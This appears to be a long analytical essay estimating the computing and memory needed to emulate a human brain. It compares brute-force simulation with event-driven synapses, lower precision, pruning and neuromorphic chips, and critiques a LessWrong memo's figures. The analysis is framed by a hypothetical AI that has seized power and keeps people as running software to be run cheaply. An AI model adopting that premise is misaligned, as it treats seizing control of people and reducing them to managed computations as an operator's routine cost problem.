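# Running emulated human minds for far less than a neuron-by-neuron simulation costs

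## Brain emulation, levels of detail and tests of success

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, so that it behaves as that brain would for the same underlying reasons. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If an artificial intelligence took power and kept people as running software, the computing needed for each mind would depend on the method. The direct method is brute-force simulation, which updates every neuron and synapse of a detailed model at every small time step, whether or not anything happened there. Optimized emulation is any method that uses much less computing. Whether a particular way of reducing the computing leaves the mind intact depends on what the model has to preserve.

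### Neurons, synapses and arithmetic

A human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, cells that signal to one another. Each neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. Signals arriving on its branches, called dendrites, raise or lower the voltage, and when it rises far enough the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along an output fibre called the axon. At synapses, the junctions with other neurons, the spike usually releases a chemical that slightly changes the voltage of the next cell. Each neuron has about ten thousand synapses, so the brain has about 10¹⁵ of them. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons respond, which affects mood, learning and perception.

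Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and some appear or vanish over days and months. These changes are called plasticity, and the rules that govern them are the brain's update rules. No emulation of a person can do without these rules for long. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a model with frozen synapses would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories.

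Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second. If one synapse takes ten operations to update and the computer updates it a thousand times a second, simulating that synapse requires 10,000 FLOP/s. An emulation runs in real time when one second of its experience takes one second of clock time.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the word "emulation" from computer science. A program that emulates an old home computer reproduces the processor, the memory and what they do to the stored bits. It leaves out the currents in the transistors, which make no difference to the software. A simulation, in their usage, only has to match the outward results. (In "brute-force simulation" the word has its looser everyday sense of running a model numerically; such a run may well be an emulation.)

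They give the distinction a mathematical form in a footnote. Let a system have a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the system has its own state and its own two rules:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F = f up to a one-to-one mapping h from brain states to model states, so that h(f(I, x)) = F(I, h(x)). This means that updating the brain state and then mapping it to a model state gives the same result as mapping it first and then updating the model. The outputs then match because the dynamics match, rather than because of a convenient choice of the read-out rule G.

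A good read-out can produce realistic behaviour largely on its own. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome, or wiring diagram, of the 302-neuron nematode worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fruit fly. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network, the decoder G, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for imitating the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the decoder was trained, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's without loss.

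This exercise targeted a claim by the company Eon Systems, in March 2026, that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 simple spiking neurons with about 50 million connections from a real fly's connectome. A handful of the model's output neurons steer a virtual body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate fly movements, produce the steps. The company says that learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The walking in the video is no evidence of an upload, but the fly has a better claim to being one than the sphinx does, because its wiring comes from the right animal and earlier work had shown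 that the wiring predicts some feeding and grooming circuits.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

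Some philosophers want more than F = f. *Duplicating the Brain*, a paper on brain-like hardware, reserves the word "duplicate" for systems that share the brain's relevant measurable properties and causal processes. It classes systems that share only the brain's mathematical structure as simulations, which would probably include an emulation on an ordinary digital computer. The objection matters mostly for consciousness, and it applies equally to all digital emulations, however much computing power they use.

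### Chaos, noise and a usable standard

Taken strictly, the footnote's definition rules out any model of a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow until the later states are unrelated, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. No scan will capture a brain's starting state exactly, so any model's spikes will eventually differ from those the original would have produced.

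The same would happen to two biological copies of one brain, and nobody would conclude that one was a fake. Synapses release their chemicals unreliably, heat jostles molecules, and some processes inside a synapse involve so few molecules that single chance encounters decide the outcome. People think and remember despite this. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest the softer standard that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation's history will then differ from the one the original would have had, but it will be practically indistinguishable from one the original could have had.

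Savings in computation are conceivable only because this standard limits the precision an emulation needs. Storing a continuous quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or about six decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio that seven or eight bits can represent. Precision finer than the noise would not improve the emulation. Where randomness plays a functional role in the brain, a computer can supply it with a random number generator.

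Noise pushes in all directions and partly averages out, while a simplified model tends to err in the same direction each time. If a model always strengthened a certain class of synapse slightly too much, the error could be far below the noise in any one millisecond and still add up over years to a different person. For every shortcut, the comparison with noise therefore has to cover the slow variables over long periods as well as the voltages over short ones.

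### Eleven levels of detail

The equation F = f also doesn't specify what the state x includes. The state could be the position of every molecule or the average activity of each patch of cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
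| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also membrane voltages, ion channels, ion concentrations and currents |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of the cell |
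| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins are joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most of the argument about cheap emulation concerns levels 3 to 6. A level 3 model might represent the brain as a hundred million populations of neurons, each with a firing rate that the computer updates a hundred times a second. It has no spikes, so it loses anything the brain does through the exact timing of single spikes. Some learning seems to depend on that timing, because certain synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two neurons fired first, to a precision of under five milliseconds.

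Level 4 models each neuron individually, typically as a point neuron, which has no spatial extent, usually has a single voltage, and follows a rule for when to fire. The most common kind adds its inputs to a running total that leaks away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Eon's fly is a level 4 model, but it leaves out most of the synaptic change.

Level 5 restores the neuron's shape with a compartment model, which divides the neuron into electrically linked pieces. Each piece has its own voltage and ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. Shape matters because inputs that arrive close together on one branch of a dendrite can interact, so a single neuron may perform some of the computations of a small network. Level 6 adds the chemistry inside and around each compartment, including the neurotransmitters and some of the processes by which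 activity causes lasting changes.

Levels further down the table need far more computing power, since there are more things to track and they change faster. Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimate that emulating a human brain in real time would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at level 3 and 10²⁵ at level 6. Levels further up require more understanding. A level 10 model would need an enormous amount of simple data but hardly any theory of the brain, because the mechanics of molecules are the same everywhere and physicists know them well. To write a level 1 model, somebody would have to know what each part of the brain computes and how this particular person's version differs from everyone else's.

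Human researchers lack that understanding, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run at a lower level than mature ones and to include detail that later turns out to be unnecessary. A superintelligence might lack it for much less time. It could run one very detailed emulation, find out which details mattered, and move up the table. How far up it could move depends on the brain, not on the researcher's intelligence, because a higher level works only where the fine detail makes no difference to what happens on the larger scale.

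Researchers have not settled where that point lies. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if mature ones could mostly run at 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum that could capture an individual, but that level 6 or lower was more likely to be required. The workshop was small, but nearly two decades later Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question among the field's central unknowns.

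They nevertheless now define "emulation" more strictly. In their table, a "minimal brain emulation" has a complete and verified connectome, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and plasticity that includes the growth and pruning of connections. Models built from point neurons do not meet this standard. By this definition, a level 4 model of a person could not be an emulation however well it performed. That seems too strict here, because the open question is how much of that detail can be dropped. The older definition is more useful, since it only requires an emulation to reproduce the causal workings of a brain at a chosen level of detail, and treats whether that level is good enough as a separate question.

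### Tests of success

Good enough for what? Sandberg and Bostrom's first two criteria concern the scan and the database built from it. The rest apply to the running model:

- Criterion 3, functional: the model shows basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep.
- Criterion 4, species-generic: it shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn.
- Criterion 5, individual: its activity is more like that of the original brain than that of any other, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills.
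- Criterion 6a, social role: it can fill a particular place in society, such as a job. In the limit, people who knew the original could not tell the two apart from their answers.
- Criterion 6b, mind: it has subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had.
- Criterion 6c, personal identity: it is a continuation of the original person, so that the original would have reason to care about its future as their own.

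The criteria do not quite build on one another in numerical order. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unclear how the last three relate to each other or follow from criteria 4 and 5, and they leave those three aside. An improved version of the diary model might pass 6a, at least for a time, even if nothing inside it resembled a brain. Criterion 5 is also weaker than it sounds, because a rather poor copy of someone could still be more like that person than like anybody else, and a copy with "most" of the person's memories could still lack many of them.

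There is no agreed test for 6b or 6c. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a reply to Eon from a group working on how to validate brain emulations, says any list of criteria must almost certainly include the model's internal states, both while the animal is doing something and while it is not. This is sensible, since the sphinx would pass a test of walking. But matching internal states would establish 6b or 6c only for someone who already believed that the right internal states are sufficient. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports many disagreements, even among people who work on preserving brains for later revival, about how much detail personal identity requires. Their common response is to preserve as much as possible, which would not help an operator trying to cut costs.

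### Four kinds of saving

An operator could cut costs by running the same model more efficiently. The equations stay the same, but the computer avoids unnecessary work. For example, it can skip updating a synapse until a spike reaches it, then calculate in one step how the synapse changed in the meantime. If the results match the original model's to within the brain's noise, F is unchanged and the emulation meets the same criteria as before.

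Replacing each compartment model with a point neuron moves the emulation from level 5 to level 4 and discards state variables. The simpler model no longer maps one-to-one to the detailed model, because many detailed states now correspond to a single simple one. The result may still be an emulation at the coarser level. Whether it is still the same person, or conscious, depends on whether identity or consciousness requires the discarded variables.

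A trained imitation of the whole brain does not model its parts. One trains a network to reproduce what a brain, or an emulation of it, does, using whatever internal rule the training finds. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has started a project of this general kind. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans blur together the activity of many neurons, so the project could not produce an emulation of any of its volunteers. An AI that already had detailed emulations to learn from would have much better training data, including every internal signal. It could train the network to match those signals as well as behaviour, though this still would not guarantee F = f.

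Slowing an emulation down lets it run on a much smaller machine but doesn't reduce the total computation needed for a given amount of experience. At a thousandth of real time, the emulation needs a thousandth of the FLOP/s, but a year of experience takes a thousand years. For a model that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in real time, a year of experience takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at either speed.

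## What a neuron-by-neuron simulation costs and how the same model can run for less

Running an emulation more slowly doesn't change the total amount of computation, so saving resources requires reducing the arithmetic or memory needed for each second of experience. Large reductions are possible without simplifying the neurons, because nearly all the computation in a brute-force simulation goes to synapses where nothing is happening.

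### The cost of brute force

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two models of the human brain. One uses the simplest kind of spiking point neuron. The other, which they call "moderately complex", divides each neuron into five compartments. This section uses the second model as its baseline. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes, and how the resulting currents change the voltage. The synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resources, which then recover. A synapse that has just carried a burst of spikes therefore responds differently from a rested one.

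The computer advances everything in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of experience. One step takes about 8 operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron, which makes 80,000 and 3.45 million FLOP/s. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8.0 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

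The unit costs come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *Data Repository* (2026), the data files behind the 2025 report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, gives these costs with a full accounting. The aggregator PulseAugur lists the memo's author under the username djbinder. The accounting is in the appendices, which djbinder describes as rough estimates mostly written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, so it needs checking. Most of it holds up, but a few errors affect the conclusions.

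The neuron figure looks sound. It equals 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs between a few hundred and well over a thousand. The synapse figure is less well supported. Synapses account for most of the total, but Zanichelli and colleagues concede that the literature on how much computation synapse models need is much thinner. The number of synapses is also uncertain. The baseline allows about 2,000 per neuron, while Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, use the traditional round figure of 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, which would raise the total to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

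Older estimates vary much more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for levels 4 to 6 as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Across all the levels they estimated, the figures ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. The new baseline falls between the figures for levels 4 and 5, which is about right for a model with very few compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, so the baseline is not an upper bound.

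The baseline also leaves out neuromodulators, the brain's non-neuronal cells and long-term plasticity, which an emulation needs to form lasting memories. djbinder's central guess is that adding this plasticity would double both the arithmetic and the memory, to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The memory figure is firmer, because a synapse that learns has to store more about its recent history, roughly 32 bytes instead of 16.

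Moving data is a harder problem than arithmetic. djbinder counts in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Without long-term plasticity, 34,000 chips could store the synapses, and 209,000 could do the arithmetic, at 67 trillion operations per second each. But the computer also has to fetch every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 per second ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second

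An H100 reads about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so reading the data alone would require nine million chips. djbinder supposes that reusing data already on the chip could cut this tenfold, and estimates that a brute-force emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips. No benchmark supports the tenfold cut, so the true number could be several times higher.

Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about existing hardware, concluding that the human model is within reach of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. They use the cluster's theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which the chips reach only when multiplying large, dense matrices. The scattered connections between neurons don't form such matrices. On the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, the cluster would reach 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or twice that at reduced precision, which is slightly less than the baseline requires even before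 accounting for memory limits.

### What researchers have run

No one has run the baseline model at human scale. The closest attempt is a 2024 simulation by Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, but all the neurons were simple and of one type. It ran on more than 14,000 GPUs. According to the companion guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, about 120 times slower than real time.

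The model is impressive mainly for its size. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. When they converted the model's spikes into predicted brain scans, these correlated moderately with Feng's real scans. Many networks with quite different wiring could probably match such a blurred signal equally well, so the model is hardly an emulation of Feng.

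Most of the engineering went into communication between chips. Each chip can easily update its own neurons, but a spike may have targets on thousands of other chips, and direct links between all of them would clog the network. Lu and colleagues sorted the chips into groups that exchanged spikes directly within the group and sent spikes for other groups through a bridge, which forwarded them together. The software also overlapped sending, computing and receiving so chips spent less time waiting.

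Wang and Aimone note that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. They infer that including every synapse would take roughly the largest supercomputers available today. That is fair as a statement about size, but at the same efficiency the full network would still run 120 times too slowly.

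The mouse simulation that the Allen Institute announced in November 2025 took the opposite approach, modelling a much smaller brain in much more detail. Researchers there and at Japan's University of Electro-Communications modelled the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Each neuron had its branching shape and many compartments. The model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes and a speed above 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The announcement gives no running speed, so it is evidence only of scale. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as this model. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described the hardware for a human emulation as on the order of an entire data centre.

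Engineers have made small brain models run much faster without changing the equations. In 2014 neuroscientists published a model of all the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex, and it became a standard benchmark. Senk (2026) reviews how different groups then ran this circuit on different kinds of hardware. Within a few years the simulations ran in real time, and then faster, while using much less energy. These gains may not carry over to a whole brain, because a circuit that small needs hardly any of the long-distance communication that slowed the Fudan model.

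### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Cortical neurons fire on average one to five times a second. If a simulation updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, no spike arrives in more than 99.9% of the updates. Event-driven simulation can skip these updates without approximation because a synapse changes in a completely predictable way between spikes.

In the Tsodyks–Markram model a synapse has three changing quantities. The stock of resources is x, which is 1 when full. The fraction of the stock that a spike releases is u, which rises briefly after each spike. The current flowing into the receiving neuron is I. If no spike arrives for a time Δ, simple formulas give their new values:

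u(t + Δ) = u(t) e^(−Δ/τᵤ)

x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) e^(−Δ/τₓ)

I(t + Δ) = I(t) e^(−Δ/τ)

Each τ is a constant that says how quickly that quantity fades or recovers. The computer can leave the synapse alone for a tenth of a second or a minute, and the calculation takes equally long either way. When a neuron fires, the program does the following:

1. It looks up the neuron's outgoing synapses, and for each one subtracts the time of the last spike from the present time to get Δ.
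2. It applies the three formulas, which bring the synapse up to date.
3. It adds the effect of the new spike. The release fraction u goes up by U(1 − u), where U is a constant of that synapse. The synapse then releases u × x of its stock, x falls by that amount, and I rises in proportion.
4. It delivers the extra current to the receiving neuron and stores the new values with the new time.

The simulation still has to calculate the receiving neuron's incoming current at every step, even when no spike arrives, but it doesn't have to update each synapse separately. If the currents from many synapses fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too, so the simulation can keep one running total per compartment for each kind of synapse. Each arriving spike adds to the total, which fades at the shared rate.

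The event-driven version uses exact formulas, while the usual brute-force version approximates them step by step. The event-driven version is therefore slightly more accurate and should preserve whatever the brute-force version preserves.

djbinder counts 90 to 100 operations per spike, most of them for the three exponentials. At one spike per second, a synapse then costs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, a saving of 800-fold. The saving shrinks in proportion to the firing rate, to about 270-fold at three spikes per second. Random failures of release, which real synapses have, would add little, because the computer would only need a random number when a spike arrived.

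The model as a whole benefits much less. Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such formula, because a neuron's voltage and channels affect each other continuously. The neurons still need an update every 0.1 milliseconds, which takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. The synapses add 1.7 × 10¹⁶, bringing the total to 3.1 × 10¹⁷, 44 times less than brute force. Even if the synapses required no computation, the reduction would be only 47-fold.

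Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses would cut the computing requirement for this model by "several orders of magnitude", even if the neurons were still updated at fixed time steps. If djbinder has correctly quoted their figures for each neuron and synapse, that cannot be right for a human brain, because the computation for the neurons alone limits the reduction to less than two orders of magnitude.

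Long-term plasticity may make the saving smaller still. Some learning rules depend only on the timing of spikes, and these fit the event-driven method well. Others depend on calcium inside the synapse. If the calcium simply jumped with each spike and then faded, the same trick would work. But in some models the inflow depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, which never stops changing, and the computer has to keep checking. djbinder supposes that updating the calcium 100 times a second might be enough, and that it could take 1,000. Assuming 8 operations per calcium update, which matches the supposition that full-speed updating would double a synapse's cost, the budget in FLOP/s becomes:

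| How the synapses run | Neurons | Synapses | Total | Neurons' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 ms | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| On spikes, one per second | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 95% |
| On spikes, three per second | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 85% |
| One spike per second, calcium 100 times a second | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 66% |
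| One spike per second, calcium 1,000 times a second | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18% |

The simulation in the last row costs five times as much as the one in the second. Nobody understands the biology well enough to rely on the cheaper rows, because slow learning may need updates that frequent.

Real machines would also fall short of these totals. When a neuron fires, the records of its roughly 2,000 target synapses are scattered through memory, and GPUs are slow at fetching scattered data. djbinder cites a single-GPU benchmark in which event-driven synapses gained about a third as much from the hardware as clock-driven ones, and allows another factor of two to five for sending spikes between chips. The memo's range for the whole saving is 10- to 50-fold, but the top of that range can't be achieved, because the saving would be only 47-fold even if synapses required no computation.

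The Fudan run suggests the losses could be much worse than this. An ideal event-driven version of that network, with its simple neurons firing once a second, would need only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The machine had roughly ten times that and still ran 120 times slower than real time. Some of the gap may come from higher firing rates or from software that a superintelligence would write better, but arithmetic speed was clearly not the bottleneck. No one has published a benchmark for event-driven simulation across tens of thousands of chips.

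### The arithmetic that remains

Once synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, neurons account for roughly 95% of the remaining arithmetic, unless calcium needs frequent updates. The 2% figure that djbinder uses to dismiss savings on neurons is their share before this event-driven saving. Simpler neuron models are therefore worth using if they preserve what matters. With simple point neurons, which take 4 to 40 operations per millisecond by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

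An adaptive solver could also simulate the same neurons in fewer steps, by taking long steps while the voltage changes slowly and short ones during a spike. The gain is limited because a neuron with 2,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives an input every 0.5 milliseconds on average. A solver that stops at every input would need perhaps a fifth as many steps as one with fixed steps of 0.1 milliseconds. That would bring the total below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s without changing the equations, although uneven steps are poorly suited to chips that work best when thousands of neurons do the same thing at once.

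More detailed neuron models would undo much of this saving. Simulating one compartment per neuron takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s across the whole brain, so at roughly 230 compartments per neuron, the neurons would take as much computation as simulating the synapses by brute force. Event-driven simulation would then save only about half of the total. Wang and Aimone speculate that learning and dendrites will eventually make neurons account for most of the computation.

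### Lower precision

Scientific programs usually store a number in 32 or 64 bits. An H100 GPU does arithmetic twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, and each number takes half the space. A 16-bit number carries about three decimal digits, or roughly ten bits of precision, which is more than the seven or eight bits that electrical recordings from brain tissue seem to justify.

Rounding is probably harmless for a voltage that fluctuates from moment to moment, except close to the threshold for firing. It is more dangerous for values that change slowly. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1, and learning increases it by 0.0001 each time. Near 1, a 16-bit number can only move in steps of about 0.001, so the computer rounds the result back to 1. After ten thousand repetitions the strength should have doubled, but it is still 1. The error is the same every time, so it never averages out. An emulation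 with this fault might seem normal for an hour while failing to learn anything that requires many small changes.

The program can avoid this by keeping the slowly changing quantities at 32 bits, or by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average comes out right. djbinder assumes mixed precision of this sort. A synapse without long-term plasticity then shrinks from 16 bytes to 10 rather than 8, because the 4 bytes that identify its target neuron have to stay exact. If the 16 bytes for plasticity remain at full precision, a synapse with long-term plasticity needs 26 bytes instead of 32, which saves less than a fifth of the memory.

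The memo also counts the speed gain from lower precision twice. It halves the number of operations, then divides by a chip speed that has already been doubled for the lower precision. Lower precision makes each operation faster but does not reduce how many there are. Once this is corrected, the arithmetic for djbinder's central case needs about 10,000 chips, not 5,000. Memory requires more chips than either figure, so the headline cost does not change.

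### Pruning weak synapses

A few synapses are strong and a great many are weak. Deleting the weakest 50 to 90% would reduce memory use by a factor of two to ten. djbinder calls this the most important remaining technique but notes that nobody has validated it in a biophysical brain simulation.

Unlike the savings above, pruning changes the model. Thousands of weak inputs arriving together can make a neuron fire even when no single one matters, so removing them would bias every neuron towards too little input. Strengthening the surviving synapses could restore the average input, but not the deleted synapses' responses to particular patterns. Learning may also strengthen a synapse that is now weak, which can't happen in an emulation that has deleted it.

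Some weak synapses are presumably dispensable, since the brain removes synapses all the time and people survive the loss. An operator with a complete emulation could delete a million synapses, run both versions, and compare them. But a test of a few minutes' behaviour would miss the loss of rarely used memories, which weak and seldom active synapses might help to store. An operator who wants the same person therefore needs the same evidence for pruning as for the simplified models.

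### Hardware built for spikes

Neuromorphic chips place small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which work mainly when spikes arrive. This makes them much better suited to event-driven simulation than GPUs are. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

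A human brain would need 75 Hala Points for its neurons and about 1,300 for its synapses, so synapse storage is the tighter limit even on hardware designed for the purpose. These chips also get their efficiency from using simple neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to an event-driven scheme. The best machine for the baseline model might combine conventional processors for the neurons with spike-driven memory for the synapses. An AI that could design its own chips would have good reason to build such a machine if it planned to run many minds for a long time.

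### Memory as the limit

Event-driven simulation reduces how often the computer reads each synapse, but not how many synapses it has to store. The synapses that hold a memory formed at age six take up the same space even if the memory goes unused for decades. Slowing the emulation down does not reduce the storage it needs either, although a slow emulation could keep its synapses in slower, cheaper storage.

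Hardware trends make this worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged, rising 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024, while speed rose about 42,000-fold. El Capitan has 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a little over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. On paper, its speed is several times what an event-driven human emulation with 100 calcium updates per second would need, and its memory is almost exactly what 170 trillion synapses would take up at 32 bytes each.

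djbinder concludes that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central estimate of 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The main text of the memo suggests that pruning could push these figures lower still, but the appendix shows that the central and lowest figures already include it. Without pruning, only the top of the range is left: about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour, or some $700 million for a year of experience in real time.

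That may be too low, because djbinder assumes memory bandwidth is no longer a limit once the simulation is event-driven. At one spike per second and 64 bytes of traffic per spike, the synapses generate about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second. Because the data are scattered, a chip might achieve only 10 to 30% of its normal reading speed, so the simulation would need 12,000 to 36,000 chips, which is within the 40,000. At three spikes per second, however, it would need 36,000 to 109,000, and bandwidth could again be the limit.

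The price is too high in another respect. Forty thousand H100s can perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits, more than ten times what the event-driven model with 100 calcium updates per second needs, so most of the rent pays for computing capacity the model doesn't use. A machine with more memory and fewer processors would be cheaper, and an operator planning to run emulations for years would not rent general-purpose AI chips by the hour.

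Anyone who wants to go much further has to store less per synapse. The table uses 170 trillion synapses, 80 gigabytes per chip and the same $2 an hour, and counts memory alone:

| Storage per synapse | Total memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes: full precision, with plasticity | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| 26 bytes: mixed precision, with plasticity | 4.4 petabytes | 55,000 | $110,000 |
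| 12.5 bytes: djbinder's estimate of what specifies a synapse | 2.1 petabytes | 27,000 | $53,000 |
| 1 byte | 0.17 petabytes | 2,100 | $4,300 |

One byte per synapse is very optimistic. Much of a synapse's record identifies the neuron it connects to, and how far this compresses depends on how predictable the wiring is. If a neuron picks k targets at random from N candidates, listing them takes about log₂(N/k) + 1.44 bits per connection. For 2,000 targets anywhere among 86 billion neurons, that is 27 bits, or more than three bytes. If all the targets were among 100,000 neighbours, it would be about 7 bits, leaving one bit for the synapse's strength and none for its recent history. A superintelligence might find regularities in the wiring that allow a shorter description, but it would still have to store whatever is due to one person's particular life, since that is the information it is trying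 to keep.

Even at one byte per synapse, the emulation needs about 2,100 chips, or 12,500 if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. The lower figure is roughly 200 to 500 times fewer than the 400,000 to one million chips needed for brute force. A hundredth of the original cost is therefore conceivable with every neuron and synapse still in place, but a millionth is not, so long as each synapse has its own byte in fast memory. The neurons' 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would by themselves occupy about 2,300 H100s at 16-bit precision, slightly more than the synapses need for storage, so compressing the synapses further would save nothing unless the neurons also needed less computation.

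## Replacing detailed neurons with simpler models

Once a simulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive, neurons account for most of the remaining arithmetic. Their equations have no exact shortcut of the same kind, so greatly reducing this arithmetic means changing the equations. The new model can replace the original only if the detail it leaves out makes no difference on a larger scale.

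### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Their case for leaving out small-scale detail comes down to four claims:

1. In some complex systems, large and slow processes differ from small and fast ones by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. One can then predict the large ones without tracking the small ones.
2. The brain has such a gap somewhere between the atom and the brain region.
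3. Everything an emulation has to preserve depends only on what happens above the gap.
4. The parts just above the gap are simple enough to understand, and a computer that someone could actually build can simulate them.

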